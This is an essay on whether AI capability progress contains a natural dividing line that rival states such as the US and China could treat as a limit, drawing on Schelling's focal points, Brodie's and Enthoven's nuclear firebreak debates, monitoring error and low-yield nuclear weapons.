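# Firebreaks and AI: Does Continuous Progress Leave a Natural Place for a Line?

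## Firebreaks, focal points and the question for AI

A firebreak is a strip of ground that foresters clear of trees and brush so that a fire reaching it runs out of fuel. In the early 1960s, American defence officials borrowed the word for the gap between conventional and nuclear war. They hoped that two armies could fight a hard conventional war and still both stop short of using nuclear weapons, even without a treaty, because everyone could see where the line was. Rival states may likewise want to stop each other, and themselves, short of some dangerous level of artificial intelligence (AI), but it is not obvious that AI progress has such a visible line.

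### The word and the policy behind it

The strategist Bernard Brodie (1965) wrote in *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* that the first person he knew of to use "firebreak" in this sense was Alain Enthoven, an economist who ran the systems analysis office in Robert McNamara's Pentagon. Brodie singled out a speech that Enthoven gave at a Loyola University forum in Los Angeles on 10 February 1963. The idea was older than the word, since Brodie himself had written in 1959 of "the vast watershed of difference" between using nuclear weapons and not using them.

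People used "firebreak" to mean two things. One was the observation that the world treats nuclear weapons as different in kind, which Brodie thought almost everyone had to accept. When President Truman told a press conference during the Korean War that his government had been considering the use of nuclear weapons, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, rushed to Washington to talk him out of it, and few people found the trip odd. The word also stood for a policy, which held that the distinction between nuclear and other weapons was the only practicable basis for limits in war, and that Washington should urge it on allies and adversaries. Brodie opposed the policy, which seemed to him to trust a mechanical barrier more than the wills and fears of the two sides.

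The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) sets out Enthoven's own position. It is an unsigned note of a meeting he held with military planners six days before the speech. He told them that NATO could and should have enough non-nuclear forces in Europe to hold a conventional assault without using nuclear weapons. Where both sides had comparable stocks of tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use in the theatre of battle), he saw no advantage in using them first in most situations, because the theatre would become an area of mutual disaster. He thought the weapons were still useful for deterring the Soviet Union from using its own and for letting NATO fight on if deterrence failed, but they could not make up for missing conventional forces.

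Enthoven also wanted the gap to be visible in the forces themselves. Fighter aircraft, artillery and infantry battalions of the time had both conventional and nuclear roles. He wanted two separate forces, with the nuclear one on alert but kept out of the conventional battle. The State Department memorandum records his objection that the Davy Crockett, a very short-range nuclear weapon, was vulnerable at the front and signalled an intention to go nuclear from the outset of any conflict. On this view, the firebreak was partly something governments had to create, by moving weapons and buying different ones.

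The policy depended heavily on an estimate of Soviet strength. Enthoven conceded at the meeting that NATO's existing conventional forces were inadequate, and that his argument assumed intelligence had overstated the Soviet threat. He explained his reasoning in a later interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster. A Soviet army of about two million men supposedly yielded some 175 divisions, while an American army of about one million yielded 16. When his analysts counted men, guns and tanks instead of divisions, they found that NATO and the Warsaw Pact had about the same number of soldiers in the centre of Europe. The allies were slow to act on this. The British kept about three days of ammunition for their army on the Rhine, on the theory that the war would be over by then, while Enthoven wanted at least three months' worth. In 1965 Brodie wrote that the American effort to persuade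 Europe to build larger conventional forces had failed.

The episode shows that the scheme never depended on a visible line alone. An army that expects to lose unless it crosses has a strong reason to cross, however clear the line is. Watts (2013), in *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo*, calls a firebreak "wide" or "robust" when a country's leaders are very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. A firebreak can therefore narrow without any change in the physics of the weapons, and Watts thought it was narrowing in Russia, Pakistan and India, among other countries. He also cites the strategist Herman Kahn's idea that there could be further firebreaks within a nuclear war, such as a mutual refusal to attack cities.

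### How rivals settle on a limit

Most of the vocabulary for such limits comes from the study of bargaining. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) treats conflict and common interest as parts of one structure. Enemies who disagree about nearly everything may still both want to avoid the worst outcome. When they cannot or will not negotiate, they can bargain tacitly, which means reaching mutual limits through conduct and shared expectations instead of an explicit agreement. For example, two commanders who cannot talk to each other may each want as much ground as possible without starting a battle. Each has to advance and then halt somewhere, guessing where the other will halt.

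The commanders need a focal point, an outcome that each side expects the other to expect because it stands out from the alternatives. A river might serve as one. A couple who lose each other in a large shop face the same problem, though they are not adversaries. Each has to think of a place so obvious that the other will think of it too, rather than go where they would most like to wait.

Two sides that know where to stop still need a reason to stay there. A limit is self-enforcing when each side keeps it, without an outside enforcer, because it prefers mutual restraint to what would follow a breach. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling discusses a case that McNamara had raised, a general war in which both sides strike military targets and neither launches an all-out attack on cities unless the other does so first. The two governments would need no referee, because each would spare the other's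 cities to protect its own.

A red line is a stated or understood limit that is meant to bring a response if crossed. Schelling points out that the threat "One more step and I shoot" also implies an assurance that I won't shoot if you stop. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. A red line therefore depends on the other side knowing both what will trigger the response and what will avert it.

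Governments can declare a red line anywhere, but a natural break is a discontinuity in the thing they want to limit: the cases on either side differ in kind, and few lie between. Schelling's best illustration is geographical. A war in Central Europe could have spread into Soviet territory through hot pursuit, a stray bombing raid or a small encroachment on the ground, since nothing in the landscape changes suddenly at the border. The same war could not have reached the United States so gradually, because it would first have had to extend to submarine warfare on the high seas and then come inland to the railway tracks behind the Baltimore docks, carried by different vessels from those already fighting. A conspicuous feature does not always make a credible line, though. Schelling also imagined an American government that gave up California and then vowed to stop the Soviets at the Mississippi.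 Nobody would believe the vow, even though the river is a slightly better line than any other between it and the continental divide.

Breaks matter because of salami tactics, in which one side advances in steps too small for any one of them to justify a response. Schelling's example is a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces the name to the late 1940s and the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have got his rivals to cut off one part of their own party after another, like slices of salami. A recent military case is China's use of patrols and construction to extend its control around the Spratly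 Islands.

The tactic works by shifting the dangerous choice to the rival. Once a state has advanced, its rival must either accept the change or start a confrontation to undo it. In the model in *Salami Tactics*, the rival gives way when it would lose more by retaliating than it could expect to save in present and future influence. A small loss alone seldom justifies retaliation. It may do so if the rival sees it as the first of many, so a state using the tactic has an incentive to present its aims as limited.

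Schelling connected this to whether there is a break between trivial and serious activity. Where activity ranges continuously from one to the other, an intruder can start below the level that would provoke a reaction and escalate gradually, so that no single moment calls for a response. But he thought these salami tactics sometimes fail, and that a country known for sometimes reacting when it doesn't have to may discourage small trespasses even when its commitments are vague.

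### What there is to limit in AI

The AI systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Developers train these models with software that processes enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts each model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Training requires a great many specialised chips, and the total amount of calculation is called "compute". More compute generally yields a more capable model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, report a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its score on standard tests, and a regular relation between compute and performance across fifteen orders of magnitude. These aggregate figures don't show whether a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, arrives gradually or all at once.

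Capability also changes after the main training run. Developers train the model further on chosen tasks, connect it to tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and let it use more computation on each answer. An inspector who tested the same underlying model in January and again in June could get different results. It therefore helps to distinguish a system's capability level, meaning how well it can perform a class of tasks, from what the system or its operator does.

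The United States and China, the two rivals that figure most in this discussion, have reasons to want limits on each other, but no authority above them can impose any. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each state therefore relies on its own strength, and that a rival with vastly more powerful AI is an emergency. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its system, and everyone, including the rival, is in danger if it doesn't. The danger of lost control gives the two governments a common interest of the kind Schelling described, but it does not make them trust each other. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium, arguing that militaries want precisely the hazardous capabilities it would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. If they are right, a limit between the two countries would last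 only if it were self-enforcing.

Their proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and much of the argument about red lines for AI grew out of it. The name adapts mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might covertly corrupt a training run, use a cyberattack to disable a data centre's cooling or power, or in the extreme bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange these measures in an escalation ladder. They argue that sabotage is easy and protection hard, since a buried data centre could take three to five times as long to build and spies or saboteurs could still get in. They conclude that MAIM is already the default condition between the great AI powers, and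 that it requires those powers to recognise this fact but not to negotiate a long treaty. The trigger remains unsettled. A state can expect an attack if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", yet Hendrycks and colleagues also want rivals to spare data centres that merely run consumer services. The threat can deter only if both governments roughly agree on which projects count as a bid for dominance.

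### The question and five answers

Does progress in AI contain a break that rivals would recognise without being told, as they would recognise a nuclear explosion? If not, can they still hold to a limit? There are five positions on this. Some writers hold that AI has no natural break, because capability rises in small steps and any threshold would invite salami tactics. Others see a break at automated AI research, the stage at which AI systems build their successors with no people involved. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an intelligence recursion. A treaty might instead draw the line at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, or at superintelligence, which would vastly exceed them at nearly all of it. Governments could perhaps also rule out certain uses of AI, which would not require them to agree on how capable a system is. Finally,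 a single line may be unnecessary, because rivals can restrain each other by answering larger steps with stronger measures.

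## Why limits are said to need a difference in kind

Whether AI progress contains a break matters only if rivals need a break to keep to a limit. The usual reason for thinking they do comes from the third chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, where Schelling argued that bargainers settle on outcomes that are recognizably different in kind from the alternatives. He developed this argument for ordinary haggling before applying it to war.

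### Holding at 50 per cent

Suppose two partners have to divide the profits of a venture, and each would accept 30 per cent rather than lose the deal. Any split that gives each of them between 30 and 70 per cent is better for both than no deal, and both know it. If the first partner demands 55 per cent, the second can refuse, knowing that the first would settle for less. But the first knows the same about the second. Their interests alone do not determine the split. What each partner can get depends on what he expects the other to insist on, which depends on what the other expects of him, and so on.

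Schelling argued that these expectations have to meet at a point from which neither partner expects the other to retreat. He thought people could find such a point only if it had some feature that its neighbours lacked, such as a precedent or unusual prominence or simplicity. A bargainer who has been demanding 60 per cent can drop to 50 and refuse to go lower. If he drops to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding, because any reason for stopping at 49 would apply equally to 48.

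The same reasoning applies to territory. An army that falls back to a river can assume its enemy expects it to make a stand there. Once it gives up the river, there may be no other place where the enemy would expect one. The attacker benefits too, because he can drive the army back to the river without seeming to want everything beyond it. Similarly, Schelling doubted that a negotiator could make a really firm commitment to $2.0714, because the other side would ask why not $2.0244. A principle such as profit sharing could support such a commitment, even if it produced exactly the same figure.

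Schelling tried the problem of the two silent commanders on an informal sample. Each person had a map and command of one army, and had to draw the line his troops would occupy, knowing that the armies would clash unless the two lines matched. Fourteen of the 22 people commanding one army drew their line exactly along the river, and so did 14 of those commanding the other. The remaining 15 people drew 14 different lines. Of the 56 ways to pair them across the two armies, only one would have avoided a clash. The roads on the map were as visible as the river, but there were several of them, so a commander who chose a road could not tell which one the other commander would pick.

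These players could not talk, but most bargainers can. Schelling admitted that the games alone would support only a guess, "and perhaps a wild one", about open negotiation. He also relied on the observation that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in something as crude as equal shares.

The argument assumes that each side would rather concede than fail to agree. A critic in Military Strategy Magazine objects that this leaves out an opponent who will accept any loss to get what he wants, however poor his chances. The Americans had hoped to convince the Viet Cong that the United States could tolerate more pain, and the critic quotes Schelling's own later complaint about the Viet Cong: "but they weren't rational."

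### "No gas" and nuclear weapons

Enemies at war have few chances to negotiate, so they depend more on limits that both would think of unprompted. Germany and the Western Allies refrained from using poison gas against each other's forces in the Second World War. Schelling thought this agreement was largely tacit, though he granted that it had antecedents (the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited the use of gas in war). He asked whether the two sides could have arrived at any other rule about gas without talking, such as allowing it only against soldiers, only for the defending side, only from vehicles and projectiles, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have made military sense, and some might have favoured neither side. But a rule of "some gas" would have required each government to guess how much the other would accept, where and in what circumstances, while "no gas" left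 none of these questions open. If the two sides had failed to coordinate on the first attempt, they might have lost the chance of any limit at all.

The case does not prove that simplicity produced the restraint, since each side also had to fear retaliation in kind. Schelling thought the restraint over gas and the limits in Korea were better evidence that war could be limited than anything in his theory. He used the theory to suggest what sort of terms rivals might tacitly agree on, but not to estimate how likely they were to agree. He also warned that they might have to accept terms that were unfair to one of them or a nuisance to both.

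Schelling found the same pattern in American help to the French in Indochina, where the United States sent equipment but no people to fight. He thought that Washington could have added air support and its rivals would have recognised the new limit as "air only", but that if it had sent a limited number of ground troops, it could not have conveyed in the same way how many more it was willing to send. He accepted the economist's point that equipment and manpower are interchangeable resources in a campaign, but thought it irrelevant to how limits work.

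He applied the same reasoning to nuclear weapons in an appendix to the book. Some strategists argued that a small, accurate nuclear weapon was just another form of artillery, so using one need not affect the limits of a war. Schelling replied without claiming that nuclear weapons were physically different. He accepted that their sizes, targets and means of delivery varied more or less continuously, with no natural break between some limited uses and others. Because governments could draw a line anywhere among those uses, they would struggle to justify any particular line except no use at all.

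Schelling proposed a game to illustrate the point. Each player separately writes down a limit on nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like. The limit may cover the weapons' size, their targets, who can use them or how often. The players win a prize only if they all write the same thing. Schelling predicted that players who chose simple, all-or-nothing limits would find others who had written the same limit, and that those who chose anything else would find few or none. He conceded that the game would not prove that such limits could last in a real war.

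On this account, the nuclear line rests on a tradition. People have come to expect armies not to use nuclear weapons even when using them would be to their advantage, and they have no such expectation about bows and arrows. Schelling wrote that a limit usually has to correspond to something distinctive, but that its authority lies "in the expectations themselves". Governments can therefore strengthen or weaken a limit by what they say and do. He thought that digging canals and harbours with nuclear explosives would help erode the distinction, and that even a long public discussion of a test ban would reinforce it. In the 2008 preface to *Arms and Influence*, Schelling recalled that the Eisenhower administration had officially declared nuclear weapons to be conventional. Asked in 1964 whether they might be available in Vietnam, President Johnson answered that "there is no such thing as a conventional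 nuclear weapon" and pointed to nineteen years in which no nation had used one.

So a difference in kind, in Schelling's sense, need not be a discontinuity in the technology. Nuclear weapons do work differently from other weapons, and the tradition of not using them could form around that difference. But both sides kept to the line because each believed the other recognised it.

### Catching a small breach

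Measurement error is another reason to want a gap. Suppose two countries agree to keep some quantity at or below 100. Each monitors the other with instruments whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of readings fall within 10 of the true value. Each must choose the reading at which it will sound an alarm. The table shows the chance that a single reading sets off the alarm, depending on the rival's true level.

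| Alarm set at | Rival at 100 (compliant) | Rival at 105 | Rival at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 30.9% | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 115 | 6.7% | 15.9% | nearly 100% |
| 125 | 0.6% | 2.3% | nearly 100% |
| 150 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | nearly 100% |

No alarm setting works well against a rival at 105. An alarm set at 115 misses such a rival about five times in six and still goes off 6.7 per cent of the time when the rival has done nothing wrong. If the chance that the rival had crept up to 105 was one in ten beforehand, an alarm raises it only to about one in five. A government would find it hard to justify sabotage or a trade embargo to its allies on those odds.

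The monitors could take more readings and average them. If the errors are independent, they would need 44 readings to tell 100 from 105 with a 5 per cent chance of error in either direction, and more than a thousand to tell 100 from 101. A rival who knows how good the monitoring is can always choose a smaller step. This gives salami tactics a further advantage, because a step may be too small for anyone to be sure it happened.

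Suppose instead that the technology permits only two levels, 100 and 200. An alarm set at 150 will err about three times in ten million. But the gap must be wide compared with the errors. If the standard deviation were 100 instead of 10, a compliant rival would set off the same alarm 31 per cent of the time, even though the technology still permitted no level between the two.

So a gap can help rivals agree on where to stop and help them detect a breach. A limit can have either advantage without the other. If the only possible levels were 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500, monitors with good instruments would catch every step up, but the two countries would have no obvious reason to stop at 300 rather than 400. On a continuous scale, they might settle on 100 because it is a round number but be unable to tell it from 105.

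Schelling was mainly concerned with agreement. He wrote that the need for a distinct limit was "not just a matter of making violations easy to recognize". He wanted the breach to be a dramatic act that would expose both sides to the danger of finding no other limit. That danger was his main reason for thinking that a side losing a limited war might accept defeat rather than break the rules.

### When the two sides want different lines

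Schelling called his respondents an unscientific sample, but later experimenters have used more careful methods. According to the review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, researchers have widely replicated his early findings since 1994 in games where every way of coordinating pays both players equally. Rival states are seldom in that position, because each would usually prefer a line that constrains the other more.

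Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how much a difference of interest matters. They asked people to imagine being paired with a University of Chicago student, with each choosing between the Sears Tower and the less famous AT&T Building. They would get money only if they chose the same one. When both buildings paid each player $100, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two of them drawn at random would match about 82 per cent of the time. The experimenters then added $1 to one player's payoff at one building and $1 to the other player's payoff at the other building. Only 60 per cent of 99 people then chose the Sears Tower. If both sides chose it at that rate, they would match about 52 per cent of the time, barely more often than if they tossed coins.

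The dollar probably mattered because it gave the players something else to think about. With equal payoffs, the fame of the Sears Tower is the only reason to prefer either building, but with unequal payoffs each player may also wonder whether the other will go for the extra dollar, or will expect him to. Larger stakes do not seem to solve this problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that players coordinated on the conspicuous choice more often as the stakes rose, but only when the payoffs were symmetric. With asymmetric payoffs, the stakes made no difference, and coordination stayed close to the rate that game theory predicts for players who ignore the labels and randomise. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to expect two governments to find the same line.

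Experiments that look more like bargaining have given Schelling more support. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013), each player claimed part of a stock of valuable objects without talking to the other. Some games included cues that linked objects to players, such as an object lying closer to one of them, but had no effect on what anything was worth. These cues were powerful focal points. Claiming territory or resources is probably a better model of rivalry than choosing a skyscraper, so the result makes the finding about the extra dollar less damaging to Schelling. But governments have a poor idea of what each outcome is worth to the other side. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), players who were told only their own payoffs could not ignore that information, although it did not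 help them coordinate, and the cues then had only small effects.

Players who can talk to each other can converge on things other than an accident of layout. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) let players negotiate up to a deadline, and in some games set the layout cues against equality or efficiency. The players had a strong tendency to agree on efficient divisions with as little inequality as possible.

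Schelling's informal tests fit this mixed picture better than his discussion of them might suggest. When both players gained equally from matching, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails, so random pairs would match about 76 per cent of the time. When heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and tails did the reverse, 16 of 22 people on one side and 15 of 22 on the other still chose heads, so random pairs would match about 58 per cent of the time. In another game, three players had to write the letters A, B and C in the same order, and the player whose letter came first would get the most. Fourteen of the 16 people holding C wrote alphabetical order, which paid them least.

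Players still coordinated by alphabetical order when payoffs differed threefold, but a one-dollar difference was enough to mostly stop them coordinating on the Sears Tower, despite its fame. This suggests that a line must be so obvious that the side it disadvantages cannot expect anyone to choose another, rather than just somewhat more conspicuous than the alternatives. However, the games were brief and the players had no history with each other. Governments that watch each other for years can test a line, repeat a signal and correct a misunderstanding, and these experiments did not measure how much that helps.

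### Round numbers and precedents

If people converge on whatever stands out, a limit need not mark any difference in the thing it limits. Round numbers stand out, and so do numbers that people have used before. Much of the evidence for this objection is in Schelling's own chapter. He asked 41 people to name a sum of money, which they would receive if they all named the same one. Twelve said $1,000,000, and only three gave a figure that was not a power of ten. He noticed that a car salesman who works out his lowest price as $2,507.63 is practically asking the buyer to knock off the $7.63. The governments that funded UNRRA, the relief agency set up during the Second World War, considered many formulas for their contributions and settled on 1 per cent of gross national product. A few years after the war, several oil-royalty agreements in the Middle East converged on a 50–50 split. Even lines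 of latitude had lasted as boundaries, including the thirty-eighth parallel in Korea.

A focal point can also come from someone speaking first. In one test, Schelling told players who did not know each other's payoffs that one of them had proposed the letter R before the referee cut off communication. Five of the eight people in the proposer's position then chose R, as did eight of the nine who had only heard the proposal. He concluded that one side could coordinate both sides' expectations without a reply, since the other could hardly pretend not to have heard. In another game, a mediator suggested that a person who had found $16 should keep $5 of it, and all 15 players followed the suggestion.

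The objection is correct, and it shows that Schelling meant less by "qualitative" than the word suggests. The difference between 50 and 49 per cent is the same size as the difference between 49 and 48, but 50 stands out because both parties see it as an equal split and know that the other does too. His theory therefore does not imply that a limit on AI would fail unless the technology jumped at some point. A numerical limit could work if both governments came to regard that number as the place to stop.

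One weakness of round numbers is that there are so many of them. Schelling found that uniqueness often mattered more than prominence. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. A government that wanted to cap the computation used to train a model could propose 10²⁵ operations or 10²⁶, and both are round. Roundness also depends on the units, since 100 miles is 161 kilometres. A party that dislikes the obvious number can exploit this. When Schelling gave players two incomes and asked them to share a tax, most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details of family size and spending habits, most went back to an equal split, because too many considerations competed. He observed that a negotiator who disliked the likely outcome could deliberately confuse the problem by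 finding several definitions for every term.

Negotiation can solve much of this problem. If two governments can talk, they can specify a figure, a unit and a method of counting, and neither has to guess the other's choice. The claim that limits need a difference in kind is therefore strongest for rivals who cannot communicate, or who communicate only through their actions. It is weaker for the United States and China, which can talk through their embassies.

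Neither a treaty nor a precedent makes 105 any easier to distinguish from 100, though. Rivals who choose a point on a continuum must pay for precise monitoring or tolerate small breaches. They can tolerate small breaches if the limit is well below the point where the danger begins. If nothing terrible happens below 200, for example, two countries could agree on 100, set their alarms at 150 and ignore a rise to 105 or 110. The unused range between the limit and the danger would help with detection in the same way as a natural gap. But the countries would have to give up any useful activity in that range, and they would need to know roughly where the danger begins.

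## How low-yield nuclear weapons were said to blur the line

The atomic bomb that destroyed Nagasaki exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, far more than any conventional bomb. That gap gave rivals an obvious place to stop and made a breach easy to detect. But within two decades, American designers had built a nuclear weapon that could explode with the force of only ten tons, and conventional bombs later matched that force. A firebreak that depended on explosive force would therefore have disappeared.

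### Where the yields meet

The Davy Crockett, which the US Army kept in service from 1961 to 1971, was a recoilless rifle that fired a small nuclear projectile up to about two and a half miles. According to Brookings' *The Davy Crockett*, its 51-pound warhead was the smallest and lightest of its type that the United States ever deployed. At its lowest setting, the warhead had two to four times the force of the bomb that wrecked a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995.

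The conventional bombs that match it came later. Collins (2017), in *What to Know About the GBU-43/B, 'Mother of All Bombs'*, describes a 21,000-pound American bomb, usually called MOAB. Engineers developed it in nine weeks in 2003, and US forces first dropped it in combat in Afghanistan in 2017. Business Insider's *Russia's 'father of all bombs' is 4 times stronger* gives its yield as about 11 tons of TNT and a Russian rival's as 44 tons. The Russian figure is doubtful. The German arms analyst Sascha Lange, interviewed by Hoffmann (2007) in *Questionable Claims*, thought the Russian bomb was probably weaker than MOAB and that a video of a massive explosion proved little.

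| Weapon | Type | Force in tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| Davy Crockett, lowest setting | Nuclear | 10 |
| MOAB | Conventional | About 11 |
| Davy Crockett warheads tested in July 1962 | Nuclear | 18 and 22 |
| Russian bomb of 2007 | Conventional | 44 (claimed) |
| Davy Crockett warhead, highest setting | Nuclear | 1,000 |
| Nagasaki bomb | Nuclear | 20,000 |

Even without the Russian bomb, conventional and nuclear weapons overlap, but only in the size of the explosion. MOAB has to be pulled out of a transport aircraft by parachute, and it yields little more than its own weight in TNT. The Davy Crockett's warhead, at its lowest setting, yielded about 400 times its own weight, and a few soldiers could carry the whole system.

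Nuclear weapons also give off radiation, which matters more as the weapon gets smaller. Radiation weakens with distance faster than blast or heat, so in a very large explosion most people close enough to get a lethal dose are also within reach of the blast or heat. In an explosion equivalent to less than a thousand tons of TNT, radiation reaches further than the other effects that would kill or injure soldiers, and it determined how far away friendly troops had to stay. So as designers reduced the force of nuclear weapons towards that of conventional bombs, radiation made the way they killed less like that of conventional bombs.

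In RFE/RL's *Moscow Announces Powerful New Bomb* (2007), Aleksandr Rukshin, the deputy chief of Russia's armed forces, draws the same distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons while boasting about a new conventional bomb. He calls its effectiveness "comparable to a nuclear bomb" but emphasises that it does no ecological damage, evidently expecting his audience to care about the difference.

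The firebreak therefore depends on how a weapon gets its energy, not how much it releases. Two governments that tried to draw the line by explosive force would have had trouble even with a single type of warhead. In July 1962, the United States tested two stockpiled Davy Crockett warheads in Nevada, which yielded 22 and 18 tons. Only the larger explosion would have violated a 20-ton limit. A ban on any nuclear yield would have covered both, while still allowing a 44-ton conventional bomb. Explosive force varies continuously, but a weapon either sets off a nuclear reaction or it doesn't. If AI has a comparable firebreak, it would have to depend on a feature of the system that is as clearly present or absent as a nuclear reaction.

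### The case for zero

Schelling argued for a line at zero because rivals would struggle to agree on any other. Supporters of the firebreak also objected to limits by size because an enemy hit by a small nuclear weapon might mistake it for a larger one, or pretend to, and reply with something larger still. Brodie called this the standard argument against treating differences of size as a firebreak, though he did not accept it.

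This argument has some force even if both sides are honest. The soldiers nearest the explosion would be in the worst position to measure its size, and their government would have to decide how to reply before anyone had collected good evidence. Each side would also have to trust the other's estimate of the size of its own weapon. These problems don't arise under a rule against using nuclear weapons of any size.

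Enthoven complained that the Davy Crockett would signal to an enemy, before anyone had fired, an intent to use nuclear weapons from the outset. A small weapon with a short range has to be near the front, where a conventional attack may overrun it, so the enemy has grounds to expect its owner to fire early. According to the memorandum of his 1963 meeting with military planners, which the State Department later published, Enthoven also thought that the army could not adequately control the weapon as it was then organised. He had a similar objection to nuclear land mines, which might be valuable for protecting the border but only if NATO was ready to escalate immediately.

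He thought that restraint sometimes served American interests. At sea, he argued, the United States was better off if neither side used nuclear weapons, because Soviet submarines could find American surface ships more easily than the Americans could find the submarines. Even the US Navy saw no net advantage in using nuclear weapons against submarines. The unnamed official who wrote the memorandum commented in capitals that this was the first crack in the military's belief that nuclear warfare would always favour the American side.

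But Enthoven did not want the Soviet Union to be certain that NATO would not cross the line. He acknowledged that tactical nuclear weapons could deter the Soviets from massing a decisive conventional force, since troops packed together for a breakthrough would be an easy target. That threat works only if Soviet commanders think NATO might use nuclear weapons first, so a completely convincing firebreak would remove some of the deterrence Enthoven wanted to keep.

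### Brodie's objections

Brodie built much of his criticism on this conflict. He accepted that the distinction existed but questioned whether Washington should go on strengthening it or merely adapt to it, perhaps as little as possible. Calling the atomic bomb "just another weapon", he wrote, had always been insensitive, even if not wholly illogical, because it ignored a distinction, "however arbitrary", that most of the world was obviously going to insist upon. He also reported that almost all professional soldiers had come to regard nuclear weapons as out of bounds in small operations, a change that had taken place over the previous six or eight years. During the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island held by the Chinese Nationalists, some people had still insisted that the United States should intervene with nuclear weapons or not at all.

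Brodie's main objection was that supporters of the firebreak paid too little attention to what the enemy wanted. They asked whether an enemy could mistake or exaggerate the size of a nuclear explosion, but not why he would want to exaggerate it. An enemy who was terrified of nuclear war would have strong reason not to pretend a small weapon was a large one. Brodie thought the general horror of nuclear weapons made automatic escalation less likely, because a government would hesitate to use such a weapon even in reply to one.

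Brodie illustrated this with an imaginary fight over Berlin. Soviet troops stop an American convoy on the autobahn, shots follow, and both sides rush in reinforcements. The outnumbered Americans threaten to use nuclear weapons and, when the threat fails, fire two or three at military targets to show their resolve. People who spoke of the "escalatory effect" of nuclear weapons usually assumed that the Soviet Union would answer with more and larger ones. But the Soviet leaders in this scenario had never wanted a war over Berlin, and Brodie argued that they would contemplate such a reply with "utter dismay". He suggested that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons might therefore check a conflict as readily as expand it.

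The example works because Brodie specified what the Soviet leaders wanted, though he admitted that American leaders in such a crisis might not know this. He also noticed that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, even officials who had spent months studying limited and flexible responses began to talk in absolutes. He took this as a warning against rigid war plans, but it is also a reason to want a rule that people can follow when they are frightened, even if they misjudge each other's intentions.

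Brodie then tried to set out what the keener supporters of the firebreak must be assuming. He thought they expected both sides to answer each other with greater conventional violence until they reached the nuclear line, and then to be so grateful for the line that neither would cross it. They also expected, on his account, that a line would withstand more pressure at a high level of fighting than at a low one, though he saw good reasons to suspect the opposite. He conceded that the supporters would probably not accept this description of their views. Enthoven could fairly have objected to it, because he hoped that stronger conventional forces would deter an attack in the first place.

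It is easier to defend Brodie's claim that the firebreak works only if the enemy believes in it too. A conventional war would be far too dangerous if one side thought the line would hold and the other expected any fighting to turn nuclear. In 1965 the Soviet Union did not seem to believe in it. Its military writers had been sceptical and even derisive about the American distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear war, and had softened only slightly in the previous two years. American supporters of the firebreak therefore had to hope that their arguments would also reach the Soviet government and persuade it.

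Brodie thought it was better for the West if Soviet leaders were not persuaded by American ideas about the firebreak, because a government that expects every clash to become nuclear will avoid clashes. He explained the Soviet retreat over Cuba this way, saying that Soviet leaders seemed afraid to let an American destroyer fire even one shot across the bows of a Soviet merchant ship. If they had shared the American ideas, they might have let the crisis get much worse before backing down.

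Cuba is weak evidence for this, because the United States also had stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean, and Soviet leaders could have feared losing a purely conventional fight. Berlin is better evidence, because the Soviet Union had the local advantage there, yet its conduct over the city improved immediately after the missile crisis and stayed better for a long time. If Soviet leaders had believed that the fighting would stay conventional, they might have been more willing to use that advantage. Brodie also cited the French writer Raymond Aron, who observed that each superpower seemed to favour the strategic ideas that better suited the other's forces.

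Finally, Brodie argued that confidence in a firebreak removes a reason for restraint in conventional fighting. The more certain both sides are that nuclear weapons will stay out of a war, the more troops each can risk committing. He noted that China had entered the Korean War after watching the Americans fight for five months, sometimes desperately, without using nuclear weapons. He said only that this "could be relevant", and many other things affected China's decision. He saw the same problem in Vietnam in 1965, when China was threatening to intervene and both sides seemed to have stopped thinking about nuclear weapons. He allowed that neutralising nuclear weapons might be worth this drawback.

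Supporters of the firebreak agreed that Soviet disbelief might help prevent a war, but thought it would be much more dangerous if a war began anyway. Brodie called this weighing of the risks reasonable but thought it mistaken. His own relied on American superiority, which he thought would matter more to Soviet leaders as a conflict escalated, but that superiority did not last. Watts writes that once the two countries reached rough nuclear parity in the early 1970s, each could answer a first strike with devastating retaliation, and that leaders on both sides came to see the firebreak as wide and worth keeping. If so, Soviet leaders came to believe in the line, though probably more because of the two countries' arsenals than because of anything they had overheard.

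### Arguments over smaller weapons

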